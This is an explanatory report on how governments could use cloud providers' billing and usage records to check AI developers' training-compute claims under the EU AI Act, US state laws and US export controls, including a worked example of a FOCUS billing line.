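# Using cloud usage records to check compliance with AI compute rules

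## What does it mean to oversee AI development through cloud metering?

Cloud metering is how a company that rents out computers records each customer's use in order to bill for it. In AI, customers rent specialised chips, and the records show how many each customer held and for how long. Several researchers have proposed that governments use these records to check AI developers' reports of how much computation went into their models. That amount matters because some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, place extra duties on developers of models that took more than a set amount of computation to make.

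### Renting, training and counting

The chips used for AI are called accelerators because they speed up the arithmetic that AI requires. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Developers of the largest models use tens of thousands of accelerators at once, in data centres that supply power, cooling and fast links between chips. These data centres cost so much to build that many developers rent accelerators from a cloud provider instead. The provider assigns a set of accelerators to the customer, the customer runs its own software and data on them over the network, and the provider charges for the time.

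*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as owning very little of the compute they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes deals with SpaceX, Google and others. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own enormous stocks of chips, so in their case the developer and the provider are part of the same firm.

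An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, chips called accelerators repeatedly run data through the model and adjust the parameters a little each time. The first stage, pre-training, is usually by far the largest, and smaller rounds such as fine-tuning follow it. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. Developers use accelerators for training, inference and many experiments that never become products, so a large cloud bill is weak evidence of a large model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

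This report often uses three units. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP that a law or guideline counts towards developing it. FLOP/s measures speed in floating-point operations per second. A GPU-hour is one GPU assigned to one customer for one hour, busy or idle, and is close to what a cloud provider bills.

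*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a small example. NVIDIA's A100 accelerator has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so one A100 running at peak speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Real workloads fall well short of the peak. At 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved), the chip performs only about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week, but the bill shows 168 GPU-hours in both cases.

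### Why laws count computation, and who does the counting

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At full speed, 1,000 A100 GPUs would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

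Legislators worry about what a model can do, and training compute is only a proxy for that. Heim and Koessler argue that it is the best proxy available for an initial sorting of models. Models with more training compute tend to be more capable, a pattern that researchers have measured and call scaling laws. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The estimate is cheap to make, and because compute rises with the cost of training, a high threshold exempts small firms. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also check the figure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) makes a more modest claim, that laws use training compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

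Training compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations. A dangerous specialised model of that size would fall far below either threshold. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. Heim and Koessler accept this, and conclude that crossing a threshold should trigger a closer look at a model but not determine which safety measures it needs. They are also not very concerned about the exact method of measurement, because the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for sorting models into rough classes, but it is less reassuring for a regulator who has to decide whether a developer slightly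 over or under the line has broken the law.

The developer designs the training run, holds the logs and counts the compute used, and under these rules it must also notify the authorities. Crossing the compute threshold brings costs and scrutiny, so a developer close to it has a reason to prefer whichever counting method gives the lower figure. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warns that self-reports may not always be reliable as such incentives grow, and found that neither the US order nor the EU's then-proposed act had developed practical checks such as random inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further and treats thresholds as impossible to verify or enforce without outside visibility into computing use.

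A regulator could also demand the developer's own training logs or hear from a whistleblower. But a cloud provider's records have an advantage over both because someone other than the developer makes them at the time of use and, since they are used for billing, has a financial reason to keep them accurate. The advantage is smaller when one firm is both provider and developer. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such internal use as well, which would create the records but would not make them independent.

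### Where the proposal came from

Proposals to police AI training by monitoring chips predate those based on cloud bills. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) used nuclear inspections as a model and asked how a government, or a rival state, could confirm that nobody had carried out a forbidden training run. (Chinchilla is a language model whose training took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.) Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, which inspectors could check against the fingerprints. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train on hardware the inspectors did not know about.

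Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Shavit considered a world with ten million chips, some of which had been used for a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. To detect that run with 90% probability within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to take about 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector took 1,000 samples a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

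A scheme like this could establish a lot about a training run, including its total compute and the kind of data it used, and Shavit meant it to withstand state hackers. But many chips already in use lack the security features it needs, and several of its technical steps were open research problems.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud providers run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on any customer whose use approached a threshold in total operations. In a KYC check, a business verifies who a customer is and who owns or controls it. The proposal addressed a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced American chips but not from renting them through the cloud. Providers could identify customers nearing the threshold because they already bill by chip-hours, which can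 be converted into operations without looking at the customer's code or data.

Egan and Heim suggested alerts at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expected few borderline cases. In their view, most customers use either far less computing than a leading AI developer or far more, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them beforehand.

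*Governing Through the Cloud* built this into a general account of what cloud providers could do for regulators, with four roles:

- Securing: protecting the models and data on their machines from theft.
- Record keeping: retaining high-level information on who used how much computing, which providers already do to a large extent for billing.
- Verifying: checking a customer's identity, and comparing the records with what the customer has declared. If a developer reports several small training runs, for instance, the provider checks that it did not carry out one large one.
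- Enforcing: limiting or cutting off a customer that breaks the rules.

Usage records matter most to record keeping and verifying. Moving from the first to the second is a bigger step than it looks, because a provider that had kept records without putting them to any new use becomes a kind of inspector of its own customers. Heim and colleagues also separate all four roles from reporting to a government, since a provider could keep the records and release them only in response to a legal demand.

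*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a recent version of the proposal, "compute provisioning audits", which would use allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics to add up the FLOP each provider supplied to each customer. The purpose is again export control, in this case a possible cap on how much compute certain customers may rent.

### The comparison with banks

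The proposers' favourite analogy is banking. American banks must verify their customers and report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. A report is not an accusation, but it gives investigators a place to start, and it comes from a business that already handles the money.

Egan and Heim also drew warnings from banking. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty, and few banks complied. In 1985, the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. Evasion also rose, as customers began to break large sums into deposits too small to trigger a report, a practice known as structuring. The AI counterpart is split training, in which a developer trains one model in parts under several accounts or providers so that no single record shows the total compute used.

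The analogy to banking is weak because computation is harder to add up than money. Banks count money exactly, and any dollar can stand in for any other, so two deposits of $6,000 always total $12,000. But an operation that answers a chatbot user's question contributes nothing to training the next model, even if the same chip does both kinds of work and both appear on the same bill. Cloud bills also record hours rather than operations, so a provider working from them can only estimate how many operations were performed.

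An auditor who copies the wrong peak speed for a chip can be off by a factor of two before making any other assumption. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, the A100's successor, lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format. The technical note *peak FLOPS* calculates 989 trillion from the chip's design, and explains that NVIDIA doubles the figure for a special case in which two of every four values are zero and can be skipped.

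Honest parties can also disagree about how much compute a training run used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run as 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Both figures are correct, but only the second includes the repeated calculations.

Cloud computing is in one respect easier to oversee than banking. A money launderer can split cash among ten banks and recombine it later with little loss, but a developer that splits a training run among ten clouds loses the fast links between chips. Egan and Heim note that developers prefer one large connected cluster for this reason. There are also far fewer large cloud providers than banks.

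### Could have computed, did compute, and for what

Someone reading a customer's usage records may want to know how much the customer could have computed, how much it did compute, or what the computation was for. These questions are easy to confuse, but each requires different evidence.

Suppose a customer rents 2,000 A100s for a year. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time gives about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. This is the most the customer could have computed, and Heim and colleagues treat a figure of this kind as an upper limit on the customer's "compute budget". The limit is quite reliable. If the total had been 10^24 FLOP, no model trained on those chips alone could have exceeded the threshold.

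How much computation the customer actually performed depends on how heavily the chips were used. A provider can assume a typical utilisation or estimate it from telemetry, which is automatic hardware readings such as power draw and network traffic. At an average utilisation of 40%, the total falls to about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. The same bill could therefore come from a developer that exceeded the threshold or from one whose utilisation was too low to reach it.

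A bill contains very little evidence of what the computing was for. The 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP might have gone into one model, into twenty, or into answering users' questions. Egan and Heim caution that a developer's total use may be two to four times what the training took, because development involves repeated trials. On that estimate, the final model here would account for between 2 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. To learn more, a provider has to infer from the pattern of use what kind of task the chips were running. Researchers call this workload classification, as distinct from compute accounting, which estimates how many operations a customer or task consumed. Threshold laws count only the operations that went into making a particular model, so a regulator who wants to show that a developer crossed the threshold needs evidence of purpose as well as quantity.

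## Which rules could usage records help to enforce?

Laws based on training compute have developed separately from the rules that bind cloud companies. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use a FLOP figure to decide which models they cover, and they place duties on developers. Cloud companies' duties come mostly from US export controls, which depend on who the customer is and how many chips it can use. As of December 2026, no general rule in the United States or the EU requires a cloud provider to report how much computation a customer spent on training. A regulator could still use the provider's records as evidence under either kind of law, checking the amount of training computation under the first and the customer's identity and access to chips under the second.

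### Laws that count training operations

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training or planned to train a model above it, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, still more than AlphaFold 2 used. The order also required anyone with a tightly linked cluster whose theoretical peak exceeded 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s, to report its location and total computing power. A cloud provider with a cluster of that size would have reported the machines but not what its customers did with them. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect both kinds of report every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

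California then adopted the same threshold in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. These developers must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But SB 53 does not require developers to report their compute totals to anyone, so a regulator with a provider's records would have no declared figure to compare them with. The records would be useful if a developer had made none of these disclosures and the state suspected that it had exceeded the threshold.

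New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test. However, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

Neither state imposes a duty on cloud providers. California nearly did with SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Whenever a customer bought enough computing to train a model above the threshold, the operator of a large cluster would have had to verify the customer's identity and business purpose, judge whether the customer intended such a training run, keep records, and be able to shut the customer's work down. SB 53 revived much of SB 1047 but left out these requirements.

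The state laws also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute without action by Congress or a court.

### What the European Commission can ask for

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for the EU's AI Act, a model counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation, including the computation and energy used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk, the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks.

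The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when the developer learns that it will, whichever comes first. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to submit a notification before the provider has billed it for any usage. A signed order for chips is then better evidence than a usage log, because it shows what the developer expected. The bill can later help check whether the declared total was plausible. The guidelines allow developers to estimate compute from their hardware use, so the bill and the declared total could at least be in comparable units.

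Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers let the Commission ask the company that puts a model on the market for its documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. The Act calls this company the "provider", meaning the model's developer rather than the cloud company. The power should be broad enough to cover invoices and usage reports that the developer received from its cloud company, but the Act contains no matching power to demand the same records from the cloud company directly.

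So the Commission can get the records, but it gets them from the developer it is investigating. This weakens the main advantage of using records made by someone else, because the developer could hand over the bills from one cloud account and leave out those from another. Altering an invoice is riskier than giving a low estimate, and the Commission can fine a developer for supplying false information, but neither deterrent does much to prevent omissions. Google is different because a request addressed to it as a developer also covers the internal logs of its own cloud. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so it can act on outside evidence even when the developer has not notified it.

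Europe also makes large data centres report their energy use, but by site and not by customer.

### The plan to make cloud providers report training runs

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that is the closest any government has come to a general reporting duty for cloud providers. It would have applied to American companies that rent out computing and to foreign resellers of their services.

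Each provider would have had to verify the identity of its foreign customers and report to the department within 15 days of learning that one of them was training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report was to include the customer's details, the run's start and end dates, and an estimate of the number of operations. The proposal did not fix a compute threshold and left the technical definition to the Commerce Secretary. Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster with a peak above 10^20 FLOP/s.

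A provider could have estimated the number of operations from its bills. A provider that does not look at its customers' code would have found it much harder to know that the operations were part of a training run and that the model might help hackers. The proposal dealt with this by tying the reporting duty to what the provider knew, so providers that knew less about their customers' work would have had less to report.

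The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order that called for the training reports. The part about verifying customers is based on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect. A future administration could finalize that part without new legislation, but it would produce a register of customers and no figures on training.

A milder version is before Congress. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, describes the Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June 2026. The bill would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. A provider would weigh reporting against losing a customer.

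### How export law reached the cloud

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American goods need a licence to go abroad. For most of the past two decades, it held that renting out a computer was not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Under this position, a customer in Shanghai could run programs on a chip in Singapore without that use counting as an export.

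The opinion mattered little until October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China but not rentals. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), this drove the growth of businesses in places such as Southeast Asia and the Middle East that rent GPUs to customers who cannot import them.

Supporters of tighter rules often cite a purchase by Shenzhen University. In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 Chinese procurement documents, which showed that at least 11 organisations had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and H100 chips. The purchase was legal, and Amazon said it complied with all applicable American laws.

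The case shows that the gap existed, but it is a poor example of a dangerous training run because the purchase was so small. Even at one dollar per H100-hour, well below the usual price at the time, $28,000 would have bought 28,000 hours, or about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP at peak speed. That is a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Journalists found the purchase in public tenders, whereas Amazon's own records might have shown only the intermediary's name.

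A better argument for urgency comes from *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It cites reports that China may have remote access to about 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase the country's supply of advanced AI compute by about 60%. That figure is an outside estimate, and providers' records would be ideal for checking it.

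The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first extended its reach through the conditions it attaches to chip sales. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allows data centres abroad that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, each data centre keeps an inventory of its chips and reports to BIS every six months. The inventory contains no information about training, but it does limit the total chip-hours that can appear on all customers' bills to the hours that the listed chips were available.

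In January 2026 BIS also made it possible to sell NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the exporter to describe the buyer's KYC procedures and name any intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, it must not pass models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application. None of these conditions requires anyone to report how many hours each customer uses.

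### The November 2026 rule

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The owner or operator of a data centre also needs a licence if the centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones on this scale. Data centres that did so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

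Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold: more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", or TPP, in one data centre or in several that work as a linked whole. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the line lies at roughly 760 H100s. (An operator that took the doubled speed from NVIDIA's datasheet would put it at 380.)

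TPP measures capacity and involves no period of time, so it can't be compared directly with the thresholds in the AI Act or SB 53. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s. They would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese developer whose provider stays just below the line could therefore train, over about a year, a model that Europe would presume to pose systemic risk, but that model would be well below the American thresholds.

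Capacity is the easiest of these quantities for a cloud provider to document. The provider needs a list of which chips it assigned to which customers, but not a record of how heavily the chips were used. Identifying the customers is harder. BIS counts indirect access too, and it expects data centres to check whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. A provider that had sold an account to Shenzhen University's intermediary would have to find out who was using the account, as well as who was billed for it.

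Purpose matters again because the licence duty does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to display. These systems can run on the same GPUs as a language model. If a customer says it is renting 2,000 GPUs for recommendations, an allocation record cannot show whether this is true.

The rule also requires a licence for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter, or whoever passes the chips on, must file these reports, so a cloud provider has no separate duty to report its customers' use.

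The rule may change. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue it without first asking for comments. The public has until 19 January 2027 to respond. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) oddly attributes the text of the agency's own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.) Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies could be contested.

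### Should export law cover cloud access?

The November rule limits cloud access by controlling where chips go and what their owners do with them abroad. A GPU that Amazon buys for a data centre in Virginia is never exported, so a Chinese customer can still rent it. If Shenzhen University's chips were in the United States, the new rule would not have applied to them.

The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by giving BIS authority over remote access itself, wherever the chip is. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the House of Representatives passed a first version in September 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and passed the present one on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. A Senate counterpart, S. 3519, went to the Banking Committee. At the end of July 2026 it was still waiting for a vote,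 and Freshfields thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. The Act would not set a compute threshold or a reporting duty, so BIS would have to write those rules afterwards.

The argument for restricting chip rentals is that if it is dangerous for a Chinese military laboratory to own 1,000 H100s, it is hardly less dangerous for the laboratory to rent them. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate bill with Ron Wyden, also said that BIS had no authority to require a licence when someone trains a model on chips remotely. That was a good reason to pass a law, but a company that wants to challenge the November rule can now quote his statement against BIS.

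Critics object most to the bill's breadth. The House text covers remote access to any item under American export jurisdiction, which Latham & Watkins note includes everything in the United States, and it covers access that is merely negligent. BIS could act only after a finding of serious security risk, but the Commerce Secretary would decide what meets that test. A law meant for AI chips could end up governing ordinary business software.

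IAPS, which supports the bill, takes this worry seriously. It describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or transfer them to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic responded by shutting off access. IAPS doubts that existing law covers using a model over the internet, but notes that the House text would probably settle the matter in the government's favour.

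The Senate text is much narrower. It applies only to customers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and only to "infrastructure as a service", meaning raw machines on which the customer runs its own software. IAPS thinks this is too narrow, since the same customer could train the same model on a platform where the cloud company manages the machines. It recommends adding such platforms and treating finished software with more care. This scope seems sensible, since the danger of the chips is that people can train models on them.

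Another objection is that renting is safer than the alternatives. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that control over cloud access is more precise than a ban on chip sales, since a provider can limit how much compute a customer uses and suspend the customer at any time. Nobody can do that with a chip that has already been shipped to China. If American law drives Chinese customers away from foreign clouds, they may turn to domestic or smuggled chips, and no provider within reach of American or European regulators will hold their usage records. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a related commercial argument in February 2025 against the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded. He warned that limits on American technology would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers.

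This objection is stronger against a ban than against oversight. Renting out a chip is safer only if somebody monitors how the customer uses it and is prepared to act, and under the 2009 opinion providers did not have to monitor customers. The argument therefore supports something like the abandoned 2024 reporting rule, with customers allowed to rent chips and providers required to track how much they use. Cloud companies have been reluctant to draw that conclusion, partly because of the compliance costs, and a duty to hand over customers' records would also raise constitutional questions.

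### China and Britain

China regulates AI mainly through the services that companies offer to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. The measures contain no compute threshold. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, and many operators must also verify their users' real identities. A Chinese cloud provider may therefore know its customers better than an American one does. But the logs are meant for investigating security incidents and need not record the number of computing operations.

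Britain has relied on voluntary agreements with developers to let its AI Security Institute test their models. Its cloud companies must register with the data protection regulator and report serious disruptions to their services. Neither arrangement involves measuring how much computing a customer used.

### Duties on developers and on cloud providers

| Rule | Status | What counts | Duty on developers | Duty on cloud providers |
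|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Ended January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological data | Report training plans and test results | Report very large clusters, not customers' use |
| Commerce proposal of January 2024 | Not final when the order behind its training reports ended | Training of large models by foreign customers | None | Verify foreign customers; report training runs within 15 days |
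| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information; report incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's | None |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable by the Commission since August 2026 | 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP | Document compute; notify within two weeks above 10^25 | None |
| Approval scheme for foreign data centres | Created October 2024 | Chips in stock | None | Keep an inventory; report every six months |
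| H200 licence policy for China | In force since January 2026 | Type of chip; identity of remote users | None | Give the exporter KYC details and names of remote users |
| November 2026 remote access rule | In force; open for comment until 19 January 2027 | 12,000,000 TPP of capacity | None | Check customers' ownership; obtain a licence above the line |
| Remote Access Security Act | Through the House; awaiting a Senate vote in late July 2026 | Left to BIS | None | Left to BIS |
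| Cloud Security Act | Before Congress since June 2026 | Suspected misuse | None | None; reporting would be voluntary |

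## What do cloud providers already measure?

None of these rules requires a cloud provider to count its customers' training operations, so a regulator would have to start with the records providers already keep for their own purposes. Heim and colleagues sorted these records into five layers: customer details, billing data, readings from the whole cluster, readings from individual servers, and the customer's own code and data. They drew on the privacy policies of six providers, including Google Cloud and the specialised GPU clouds CoreWeave and Lambda, and on interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Billing data would be the hardest for customers to falsify, but it contains little about the work the chips did. Server readings contain much more about that work, but customers have more ways to distort them.

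### Who the customer is

Providers collect names, addresses, bank or card details, tax numbers and sometimes identity documents, mainly to charge customers and detect fraud. They also record the internet address, time, device and language setting of each visit. A customer can fake much of this information. For anyone renting enough chips to train a leading model, Heim and colleagues suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners. These checks would be too expensive to run on ordinary customers, but very few customers rent enough chips to need them.

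Each provider's privacy policy sets how long it keeps different kinds of data. Heim and colleagues give only the general rule that providers keep a record for as long as the law or a business need requires. Under that rule, providers probably keep invoices for years, because companies have to keep financial records. They may delete a chip's temperature readings, which are useful for repairs, much sooner.

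### What goes on the bill

Cloud providers usually bill by the node, a single computer that may hold several accelerators. Heim and colleagues found that providers bill on-demand nodes in increments of seconds to hours, and reserved nodes in increments of days to months. Providers also measure the data entering and leaving a cluster, and some charge for it. Records of this traffic can help show whether machines elsewhere took part in the same job. Because providers take these measurements themselves, customers have almost no way to alter the records.

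Each provider used to have its own billing format. The FinOps Foundation, an industry body for people who manage companies' cloud spending, supports a common one called FOCUS. Its *FOCUS Specification* page lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent as having released support for it. The foundation also names Nebius, a specialised GPU cloud, as an adopter. With a common format, a regulator could combine records from several providers without converting them first.

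The invented line below uses fields from version 1.4 of the format, the FinOps Foundation's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026).

| Field | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceProviderName | Example Cloud | Company supplying the service |
| BillingAccountId | 48213 | Account that receives the invoice |
| SubAccountId | 48213-07 | Part of the account that used the machine |
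| RegionId | north-2 | Area where the machine stands |
| ResourceId | node-0816 | The machine |
| ChargePeriodStart | 14 September 2026, 13:00 | Start of the period charged |
| ChargePeriodEnd | 14 September 2026, 14:00 | End of the period charged |
| ChargeCategory | Usage | Separates usage from purchases, taxes and credits |
| SkuPriceDetails | InstanceType: H100x8; GpuCount: 8 | Type of machine and number of GPUs |
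| ConsumedQuantity | 1 | Amount used |
| ConsumedUnit | Hours | Unit for that amount |
| CapacityReservationId | cr-31 | Reservation the machine belongs to |
| CapacityReservationStatus | Used | Whether the customer took up the reserved machine |
| BilledCost | $24.00 | Amount invoiced |
| Tags | project: assistant | Label chosen by the customer |

The line shows that account 48213 held one machine with eight H100s for one hour, or eight GPU-hours. The customer in the earlier example, who rented 2,000 A100s for a year, would receive about 2.2 million hourly lines if each machine held eight GPUs. Providers may also issue one line per day.

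An auditor has to choose the right column to add up. In Microsoft's example, 24 hours of use priced in blocks of 100 hours has a consumed quantity of 24 but a pricing quantity of 0.24. Totals can also change later, because providers correct months they have already closed. *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026) says that before that version, customers had no standard way to know how a provider would present these corrections.

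The format also has fields for the company that hosts the machines and the company that issues the invoice, which helps when a reseller is involved. But in a case like Shenzhen University's, a provider could fill in every company name correctly without mentioning the university. The tag is also unreliable evidence of purpose, because the customer can write anything in it.

### What the bill leaves out

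The line in the usage record doesn't show which number format the chips used, how much computation they did or which model it was for. The number format matters because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The resource identifier refers to a machine, and the customer may have trained one model on it in the morning and served another in the afternoon.

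The hardware properties in the FinOps Foundation's *SKU Price Details* include the number of GPUs, memory size and maximum network speed. They describe the product on sale, so the network figure is the same for every customer with that machine type, however much data each one sends. An auditor usually has to work out the chip model from the machine type's name.

Some providers leave even these fields blank. When Microsoft introduced its export for version 1.2 of the format, it left SkuPriceDetails and both capacity reservation fields empty. Microsoft's field-by-field guide describes SkuPriceDetails as the same as AdditionalInfo, a field in Azure's own billing data. A regulator might therefore learn more from a provider's native records than from the standard file.

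FOCUS has these gaps because it exists to help finance departments compare and allocate costs. According to SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026), existing cloud billing frameworks were never designed for GPU clusters. Version 1.5 of FOCUS, which the software company Flexera expected around the end of 2026, is due to add the identity of models and tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. That should help a customer who buys answers from a finished model. It is unlikely to identify a model that a customer trains with its own software on rented machines, because the provider would first have to know what that software was doing.

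### Paying for idle machines

Developers reserve chips to be sure of having them, and they pay for the reservation even if the chips sit idle. AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing* gives the example of a customer who reserves 20 machines and runs 15. AWS bills the customer for 15 active machines and 5 unused ones, all at the normal rate. It charges for reserved capacity by the second, with a 60-second minimum, so it can tell quite precisely when an unused machine comes into use.

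Subtracting the unused hours gives a tighter upper limit on the customer's computation, but doesn't measure it directly, because AWS marks capacity as "used" once the customer has launched a machine in it. The GPUs in that machine may sit idle for hours while engineers fix a fault elsewhere in the cluster.

A customer can get a lower price by promising to buy a certain amount of computing, but it must pay for any shortfall. The FinOps Foundation's *Consumed Quantity* requires the provider to leave the quantity blank for the unused part. This rule does not cover idle machines reserved without such a discount, so someone who adds up the quantity column without checking the reservation status could count them as consumption.

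The account that pays may also differ from the one that controls the machines. AWS lets several accounts share a reservation, and since October 2024 the owner has been able to assign the charge for unused capacity to another account that agrees to take it (AWS's *Assign billing of your shared Amazon EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* (2024)). The date of payment doesn't always match the date of use either. Customers pay the full price of Capacity Blocks, AWS's reservations for machine learning, when they book them (AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*).

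### Power and traffic in the cluster

Providers monitor power consumption and the traffic between nodes to keep their clusters running and find faults. Heim and colleagues treat these readings as already widely collected. Traffic data can include how much each node sent, where it sent it and when. Providers also know how they wired the cluster, so they know which nodes could have worked on the same training run. A bill may look much the same whether its 2,000 GPUs are scattered across a region or connected by one fast network, but only the connected GPUs are well suited to training a large model.

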